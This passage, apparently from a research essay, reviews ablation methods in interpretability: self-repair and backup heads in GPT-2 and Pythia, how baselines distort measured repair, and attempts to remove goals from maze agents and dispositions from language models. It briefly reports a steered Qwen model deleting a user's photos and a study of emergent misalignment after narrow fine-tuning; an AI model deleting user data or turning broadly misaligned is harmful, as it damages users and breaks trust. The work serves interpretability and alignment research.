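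McGrath and colleagues were concerned that zero is off-distribution, so they used resample ablation, with replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, this brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero, as a true removal should. But the results varied widely from one replacement to another, and the researchers concluded that the method needs a fairly large sample.

The model was trained without dropout, which counts against an earlier suggestion that dropout produces backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that even without dropout, training may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

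### Where the repair comes from

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. Many heads in late layers showed self-repair, but for the same head, the rest of the network could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Self-repair even appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, whose output no other head or feed-forward layer receives.

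The only thing left to respond there is normalisation, the division by the residual stream's size described earlier. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ afterwards, the right answer's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's function. The researchers give a rough estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, normalisation offsets around 30% of that effect on average across many layers.

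Much of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons, which mostly had opposed the head's contribution before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible often differed from prompt to prompt.

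*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied self-repair on the Mary-and-John task by ablating the three heads that mainly supply the right name. Two heads that normally push down the name the model is about to predict accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, which had not strongly opposed the name before, began to promote it. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to have both heads that counteract the main ones and heads that back them up on this task.

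In many models, layers may normally counteract part of what earlier layers write. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, even without ablation. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer would then also remove the correction that normally follows it, and a researcher who expected the full direct effect to disappear would record the difference as repair. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't be the main explanation for the backups found in GPT-2.

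### Larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each source of repair in six Pythia models. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name, choosing how many so that each model lost a similar direct contribution, and then traced how much of the loss reached the output. These are the results for three of the models, in logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by feed-forward layers | Restored by normalisation | Loss that remained |
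|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

A negative loss means that the right name's lead grew. The three smallest models made up for the entire loss, while the three largest restored between 32% and 46% of it. The repair came from weaker suppression in the 410M model but from other heads in the 1B model. These figures come from one task with templated sentences, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, so extrapolating the decline to today's largest models would be risky.

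A small net response can also hide larger individual responses. In the 12B model, other heads restored only 0.071 on balance, but when Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues fixed the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully at their ordinary outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30. In the 1B model, a single backup head accounted for most of the helpful response, but fixing it raised the loss by only 0.10. Fixing the two suppressing heads as well brought the loss to 0.815, slightly more than the contribution removed. Apparently, the suppressing heads had compensated by suppressing less when the backup head could not respond.

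Compensation can also change as a model learns. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name-supplying head grew steadily during further training on the name task, then shifted abruptly.

### How the baseline changes the measured repair

The counterweight in the earlier example shows why the amount of repair a researcher measures depends on what replaces A's output. Replacing it with zero removes A's signal, and B's contribution rises from −2.5 to 0. Suppose the researcher instead uses A's output from a prompt where the other answer is right, so that A contributes −3. If B, the counterweight, still cancels the same share of A's signal, it now contributes +2.5. This looks exactly like a backup supplying the missing answer, although B's behavior hasn't changed.

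*Every Ablation Is a Dose* provides evidence that many components work this way. Its researchers varied the dose of the true-or-false signal in their four language models from 1 (normal) to −1 (inverted) and beyond, and measured 81 neurons and other directions downstream. For 68 of them, the contribution to the right verdict changed roughly along a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The slope γ is fixed for each component. It was negative for 52 of the 68, which means their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. A component that switched on only below some threshold would have produced a bend instead.

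On this account, a component with a slope of −1 appears to compensate by 1 when the signal is removed and by 2 when it is inverted. Random resampling gives a different dose on each draw, and even the mean gave doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 for some pairs of statements. The network can therefore show different amounts of repair under different baselines even though it responds in the same way each time.

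The part of the compensation due to normalisation also depends on the baseline, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, probably because swapping one or two neurons between matched statements hardly changes the size of the residual stream.

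When activations are swapped between prompts, the choice of prompt also matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) tested heads in two ways, by replacing a head's activation in an intact run and by restoring its original activation in a run on an altered prompt. The two tests give the same effect if the head's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the network. In GPT-2 Small, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt exchanged the two names, but only 0.509 when it differed more. Backup heads scored low in intact runs because the main heads were still working.

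Self-repair also occurs without zero ablation. McGrath and colleagues found it with resampling, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found it when the damaged heads stayed active. In Pythia 410M, they stored the weights of ten heads at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54.

### Telling a backup from a side effect

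*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* warns that many apparent repairs may be uninteresting effects of pushing a model off-distribution. A backup should activate when a particular function is lost, but not after an equally large disturbance elsewhere.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name-supplying heads lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then ranked all the remaining heads by how much more each mattered once the main three were gone. A known backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head.

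As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main three in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave about 40%, no better than chance. This is good evidence that the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed. Fixing the normalisation raised the original figure from 94% to 98%, so normalisation had been obscuring the backups.

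Gong and colleagues also held the eight backups at their ordinary outputs after removing the main heads, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore sustained the prediction, but this test alone can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the earlier example, holding B at its ordinary value after zeroing A lowers the lead to 1 in both networks, because it also forces the counterweight to keep subtracting 2.5. The eight heads' joint contribution was positive after the removal, which is stronger evidence that they were backups, since a counterweight that had only stopped opposing the name would have ended near zero.

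*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reaches a different conclusion about this task. Of the ten heads it could test in GPT-2 Small, seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes, so it describes the reported backup behaviour as the release of an opposition that was already there. But a head whose contribution climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 as the signal disappears also has a negative slope, and it still supplies the right name. The straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, but to judge removal, we need to know what the head contributes once the signal is absent. The researchers also say they haven't ruled out genuine switches elsewhere, meaning components that have almost no link to the signal in normal runs and become active only under ablation.

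Evidence for backups outside GPT-2 is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on repeating sequences. When added to an incomplete circuit, the heads their method selected helped more than random heads in all eight models, but more than the next most obvious heads for the task in only five.

### Reading a small effect

If an ablated agent still heads for its target, the component may have had nothing to do with the goal, or a backup may have replaced it. The size of the effect alone can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher can compare the component's direct effect with its total effect, and then look for components that matter more after the ablation than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* treats this as a fairly minor problem for circuit searches, because repair is usually incomplete and the most important components still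 stand out. That is less reassuring when the aim is removal, because even partial repair preserves some of the function.

A removal can also look complete when one inspects only the ablated component. Its output no longer varies with the input and its direct contribution is gone, but another head may compute the same thing from information still in the residual stream. Optimal ablation may make this more likely by selecting a constant that activates a backup, as it would in the three-module network.

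The obvious remedy is to ablate the backups too, but the order in which components are tested matters. Testing them one at a time in the intact model can make a main component look unimportant because a backup compensates for it, and the backup look unimportant because it is inactive. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

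## Whether any replacement yields a model that lacks the goal

Disabling a component and all its backups may leave an agent with a different goal rather than no goal. Whether the agent still has the original goal depends on what it does after the ablation, and failing to reach the target is by itself weak evidence that the goal is gone.

### What lacking a goal would look like

There is no agreed test for whether an ablated model lacks a goal, but some requirements seem reasonable. One is that the agent should be indifferent to the target, though it may still reach it by chance. Suppose one path at a maze junction leads to the target, and an agent with no interest in the target would take that path 10% of the time. An ablated agent that also takes it 10% of the time looks indifferent, but one that takes it only 1% of the time is avoiding the target. The ablated agent also shouldn't head for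 a false target, such as a place that its altered activations wrongly indicate is the target.

An ablated agent's false targets need to be compared with the intact agent's behaviour, because an agent can be drawn to irrelevant objects before ablation. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, with no door to open. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. If an ablated version of this agent went to the key, that wouldn't show that the ablation had created a new goal.

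The ablation should also leave the agent's other skills intact. An agent that can no longer follow a corridor won't reach the target, but it has lost much more than its goal. The ablated agent should behave like a reference agent without the goal, and the two should be compared maze by maze because very different agents can have the same average success rate.

A model that lacks the goal also shouldn't regain it easily. The usual test is to retrain the agent and see how quickly it relearns the goal. A test that takes less compute is to give the agent the target's location in another way. If the agent immediately heads for the target, the ablation removed information about the target but left the goal intact.

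### An agent that looks for cheese

The best-studied case is still the maze network from 2023. Another team had trained it to find a piece of cheese that was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues found that the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and an ablation that removed only the cheese goal should preserve its tendency to head for the corner.

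The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Eleven of them track the cheese, including channel 55, which is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. Mini and colleagues zeroed this channel and inspected the agent's moves in dozens of mazes. The agent's pursuit of the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and they saw no other effect.

Zeroing channel 55 may disrupt this network less than zero ablation usually does. The next block of layers begins by setting negative values to zero, so it receives the same input from a zeroed channel 55 as from one that has detected no cheese, although negative values can still reach later layers by a route that skips the block. This would explain the lack of side effects, and the other ten channels would explain why the effect was so small. By the standard of indifference, though, zeroing the channel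 only weakens the goal.

Resample ablation had a larger effect. Mini and colleagues replaced all eleven channels with their activations from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The agent behaved as if the cheese had moved, so it was still pursuing cheese, but in the wrong place.

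The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about other things, or that swapping them is itself somewhat disruptive. A second measure showed a much weaker contrast. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the agent's move probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese in the other maze was at a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Averaging over all squares probably understates the effect, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice. But Mini and colleagues also say the numbers were somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels recorded only the cheese's location.

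When the swapped-in activations indicated cheese near the top right, the agent went there, but when they indicated cheese in the bottom right, it mostly went to the top-right corner and ignored both the real cheese and the indicated location. The intact agent also often ignores cheese far from the top-right corner, so a false belief about where the cheese is explains this behaviour as well as the loss of the goal does. Taken alone, the bottom-right swaps could easily be mistaken for removing the goal.

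### Subtracting the cheese

The intervention that came closest to a clean removal was none of the standard ablations. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is what they call the cheese vector:

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted v from the activations wherever the agent went in that maze. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so the agent's first move has to match. At another square s, the result is

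A(cheese, s) − A(cheese, start) + A(no cheese, start)

which equals A(no cheese, s) only if the cheese adds the same amount to the activations wherever the agent stands. Suppose the cheese adds (1, 1) at the starting square. At a square where it also adds (1, 1), the subtraction hides it perfectly. At one where it adds (2, 1), perhaps because the agent is right next to it, a remainder of (1, 0) is left over. When the cancellation is exact, the method amounts to a counterfactual ablation in which the matched input lacks the target.

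Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to choose the path to the cheese at the decision square. It usually went towards the top-right corner instead, as an agent with only the corner goal should. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, its moves matched those it made in the same maze without cheese. In a third maze they didn't, and the researchers mention a few such exceptions. The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the vector seems to depend on the cheese's position and not on the walls.

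When Mini and colleagues added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector, the agent's moves became incoherent, so not every disturbance of that size makes the agent ignore the cheese and carry on to the corner. The control is imperfectly matched, because at this depth the cheese can influence only nearby activations, while random numbers spread over the whole grid would disturb far more of the maze.

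The same approach failed for the agent's other goal. Mini and colleagues computed a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with one whose open path reached further into the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Even if adding a vector strengthens a goal, subtracting it may not weaken the goal, and successfully removing one goal is little evidence that the method will work on another.

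### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

When Mini and colleagues posted their results online, a commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation. The channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, which is the first thing you would expect to change when the cheese moves.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that pulls the agent towards a place that normally contains the cheese. On this view, changing where the agent registers cheese is one way of changing the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that aren't motivations, so one can always point at one of them and ask where the wanting is. A more specific reason, given in another reply, was that several channels encode the cheese's location but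 seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions, which one wouldn't expect if they only recorded its location.

The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with more complicated plans. Turner agreed that redirecting such an agent this way probably wasn't practical, and said the work was interesting mainly for what it showed about how learned motivations are structured.

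The disagreement may be mostly about words when the aim is to retarget an agent, but it matters a lot when the aim is to remove a goal, and the maze experiments offer a way to test it. Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding place. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the chosen square, which averaged 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes. Editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695, and putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other cheese-tracking parts that nobody has identified.

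An agent in a maze without cheese therefore still has whatever makes it go to cheese, and one activation is enough to trigger it. Subtracting the cheese vector puts the network into roughly the state it has in such a maze. It seems to follow that the agent would still go to a location marked in channel 55 after the subtraction, although Mini and colleagues don't report trying the two together in this way. If so, the subtraction fails the last of the four requirements, because it stops the agent from seeing the cheese but leaves the goal intact. The researchers come close to saying this in an appendix, where they conclude that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at one location.

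The maze without cheese is therefore also a flawed reference, because the agent in it still has the goal but has nothing to pursue. An agent that could see the cheese but didn't care about it might make the same moves, so matching this behavior doesn't show whether an ablated agent has lost the goal or only fails to see the cheese.

A third commenter suggested trying the subtraction at other layers. Subtracting the cheese from the image itself would trivially hide it, and subtraction should keep working at later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the picture. The layer where it stops working would be roughly where planning begins. That seems a sensible place to look for the goal, since an ablation there might remove the pull toward the cheese without removing the information that the cheese is there.

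### Rival goals and what zero stands for

A later experiment on the same network shows that an ablation's effect on a single target can be misleading. Another researcher found a channel in the last convolutional layer with high values when the agent is about to go up, and zeroed it in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the ablation. It would be odd to say that zeroing the channel had strengthened the cheese goal, because the channel often pushed the agent towards the top-right corner, and removing it left less to draw the agent away from the cheese. The researcher also noticed channels in this layer that never come near zero, including one that ranges from about 20 to 55, and considered zeroing those meaningless.

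An activation of zero can represent a particular stage of a task. In a related experiment, a researcher trained a smaller network of the same type to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, and then a gem. When all four were freely available in a maze with four arms, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Strongly negative activations marked the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose to nearly zero once it had collected the item there. Setting the activations in three of the arms to zero sent the agent to the fourth in every test.

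Zero apparently represented "finished" in this network, so zeroing part of the map left an agent that competently pursued the next target rather than one without a goal. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer had a similar effect, and the agent then went for the green key 94% of the time. A mean taken over whole episodes would probably resemble the middle of the task, so mean ablation might also favour a later key, but this is a guess.

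### Removing a disposition from a language model

Goals are harder to isolate in language models, and most of the relevant experiments concern simpler dispositions. The usual method is to find a direction and project it out at every layer, which is zero ablation along that direction.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B answered 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali took the average activation before these replies, subtracted the average before the other replies, and projected the resulting direction out at all 80 layers. Jalal-Kamali found the direction using half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

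| Requests answered with a clarifying question | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The two fitted directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.82, so the method probably found something stable. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but hardly changed how often the model asked a question.

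That control is weaker than it looks. The two directions have the same length, but how far removing each one moves the activation depends on how much of the activation lies along it. At layer 40, a typical activation has a length of about 12.1 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so projecting out a random direction moves it by only about 12.1/√8192, or 0.13. Removing the fitted direction probably moves it much further. A fairer control would match the size of the change, as Kousar and Zia did in their image classifiers.

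It is also unclear what rate of clarifying questions would count as success. Four other models in Jalal-Kamali's comparison asked them in at most 5% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 60%. Pushing Llama's activations far enough in the opposite direction reduced its rate to 0 of 50. That is a better result than the ablation's if fewer questions are better, but a model that never asks, even when a request is unclear, might have acquired an aversion to asking. Determining the right rate would require a version of Llama without the disposition, which the study did not have.

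*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) handles the requirement about other skills more carefully. It studies a model's tendency to give in during a conversation after a correct first answer. Projecting out the direction can also change the first answer, so a change in how often the model gives in might only reflect lost knowledge. The researchers therefore compared only the questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. As a control, they also ablated a direction that had failed their validation test in another model. A change in behaviour there would have suggested that the ablation disturbs models generally.

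### When there is nothing to remove

An ablation can also seem to do nothing because the disposition wasn't active in the first place. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 language models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. They added it to a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned for the task, and gave the model a choice between deleting the user's photos and pressing a switch connected to nothing. The model deleted the photos 75% of the time, compared with 0% without the added direction and 13% with a random one.

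Tagliabue and colleagues removed the direction mainly by changing the weights so that no layer could write along it, which again amounts to a baseline of zero. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insults, rejects or manipulates the model. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the change.

The exception was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which treated some of the hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 conversations after the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction together, and in none before. Removing directions for fear or negative emotion, or a random direction, never had this effect. The replies read more like those of a model that misunderstood the user than those of one no longer hurt by insults. As with the cheese, the ablation may have removed the model's recognition of the situation rather than its reaction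 to it.

Tagliabue and colleagues caution that the negative result in the other models is not very informative, because those models showed no distress to begin with. Similarly, if an agent isn't pursuing its goal during the test, an ablation that removes the goal will look the same as one that misses it entirely. The ablation itself is also worth checking, because in some of the study's variants that worked on activations instead of weights, the projection onto the measured direction fell by only about 40%.

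### Using the model from before the training

For a disposition that arose late in training, an earlier checkpoint can serve as the reference. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a good candidate. It found that when positive or negative internal states were induced by adding a direction, models' later choices depended on these states even when all the visible text was the same. This dependence was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An ablation of the preference-trained model could therefore aim to reproduce the base model's near-indifference to the induced states.

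*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses an earlier model, the base reward model, to choose which neurons to ablate. Reward models score other models' answers during training, and the ones studied had learned to favour helpful answers, harmless answers or both. The researchers selected the neurons whose activations differed most from those in the base model, set them to zero and measured the change in performance. They also tried mean ablation but dropped it because its effects varied much more between models. That is a practical reason to choose zero ablation, but consistent effects may still be wrong. Selecting neurons by comparison with the base model also doesn't establish removal, which would require the ablated model to score answers as the base model does.

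*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a case in which zero ablation failed completely. The model had learned a behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four sparse-autoencoder features to zero while the model ran left the rate of that behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of programming ability.

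The paper attributes the failure to redundant circuits that compensate for the missing features. That is possible, but amplifying the features by a factor of two or five had no significant effect either. The features may have had little to do with the behaviour, and the success may have come mainly from the extra fine-tuning. Running the same fine-tuning without holding the features at zero would help test this.

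A third possibility is to keep the disposition from forming. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of directions that the model already had. Projecting out these directions at every step of fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The directions overlap with one for ordinary assistant behaviour, so the researchers repeated the test with the overlap removed. The rate was again 0.0%.

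This experiment also used zero as the baseline, but the weights could adapt to it, as they do in retraining. The model didn't become broadly misaligned while the directions were blocked, but this doesn't show that blocking them in an already misaligned model would stop it from being broadly misaligned.

The researchers also added the directions to the original model, which they hadn't fine-tuned, and it became misaligned. At high strengths, it was misaligned more often than the fine-tuned model. So even a reference model that lacks a disposition may contain most of what is needed to produce it. It is therefore reasonable to require that an ablated model be as hard to push into the disposition as the reference is, but not that it resist every attempt.

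### What each baseline tends to leave behind

These experiments and the earlier constructed examples suggest that the baselines alter goals differently. Much of the table is inferred from how the ablations work, because few researchers have examined what an ablated agent pursues.

| Baseline | What the agent tends to do afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Pursues the target less strongly, or moves on to another one | Maze and key experiments |
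| Zero, where later layers depend on a constant | Loses the goal, or reverses it and avoids the target | Inference |
| Mean | Keeps a goal that never varies; otherwise has a diluted goal or a fixed preference for the commonest target | Inference |
| Resample | Pursues a target that isn't there | Maze experiment |
| Counterfactual, target moved | Pursues a false target, which can look like avoidance if the replacement is always on the opposite side | Maze experiment for the false target, inference for the avoidance |
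| Counterfactual, target absent | Acts as if there were no target | Cheese vector, as an approximation |
| Optimal constant | Keeps its usual habits without information about the current target, and keeps a goal that never varies | Inference |
| Zero along a direction | Shows a disposition less often, or shows no change | Language-model experiments |

Whether mean ablation removes the goal depends heavily on the reference distribution. Suppose channel 55 is 5 in the cell with the cheese and −0.2 in every other cell. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, the mean in each is (5 − 99 × 0.2)/100, or about −0.15. The next block would set this to zero, so the mean would indicate no cheese anywhere. But if the reference mazes come from the agent's training, the cheese is always in one of about ten cells near the top-right corner. The mean in those cells is (5 − 9 × 0.2)/10 =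 0.32, a faint signal of cheese. The ablated agent might then go to the corner to get the cheese, and we couldn't tell this from its moves because it has a habit of going there anyway.

None of the entries describes an agent that can see the target but is indifferent to it. Zero ablation could produce such an agent by removing a constant that sets the strength of the attraction, but only if zero is the neutral value.

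### A twin that never had the goal

The direct test would be to train an otherwise identical agent without the goal and see which baseline brings the ablated agent closest to it. No published study seems to have done this.

The closest work on this question is probably Dolgova and colleagues' study of unlearning. They paired each unlearned image classifier with a retrained one that had the same random seed, and grouped the features of many such models into clusters. They could then remove features from the unlearned model, add the paired retrained model's responses to it, or replace one with the other. Their removal leaves the average activation unchanged, so it is a form of mean ablation. But they were removing the effect of a set of training images rather than a goal, and they didn't compare baselines.

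Some of the maze networks could serve as approximate examples of a model that lacks the cheese goal. The original team trained 15 networks for 200 million steps each, intending them to differ only in the size of the top-right area where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues studied the fifth. They left the first and second out of their behavioural analysis because those networks, whose cheese was always in the corner square or within the top-right 2 × 2 squares, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. One could ablate the cheese channels in the fifth network with each baseline and see which version behaves most like the first or second when the cheese is far from the corner. The comparison would be imperfect because the first two networks may have a stronger pull towards the corner, and a network that always found cheese in the same square may never have learned to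 track it.

A pair of agents built for the purpose could avoid both problems. Both would start from the same weights and train in mazes that contain cheese and keys. The original would get a reward for either, and the twin only for keys. Both would learn to navigate and to report where the cheese is, so the twin would have that information but get no reward for acting on it. Researchers would need to train several such pairs to measure how much twins differ by chance.

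They would then ablate the original's cheese-related components with each baseline in turn and check how closely its moves match the twin's, whether it still collects keys, whether it can still report the cheese's position, and how many steps of training with cheese rewards it takes to start pursuing cheese again with the ablation in place. An agent that moved like the twin and still reported the position correctly would be the first good candidate for an agent without the goal, whereas a wrong report would mean it had lost the information about where the cheese is.

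A twin would also supply what optimal ablation lacks, a description of how the agent should behave without the goal. Let T(x) be the twin's prediction on input x. Instead of the constant that best preserves the original's behaviour, one could look for the constant a that minimises

G(a) = E[L(M_A(X, a), T(X))]

where M_A(X, a) is again the original's prediction with component A set to a. Li and Janson's averaging argument still applies, so no zero, mean or resample ablation of the same component can have a smaller average loss than the best constant. If that smallest loss were much larger than the usual difference between twins, none of these baselines could turn the original into an agent that behaves like the twin, at least not at that component. If it were small, a suitable constant would exist, and the position report and the relearning test would show whether it had removed the goal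 or only imitated its absence.
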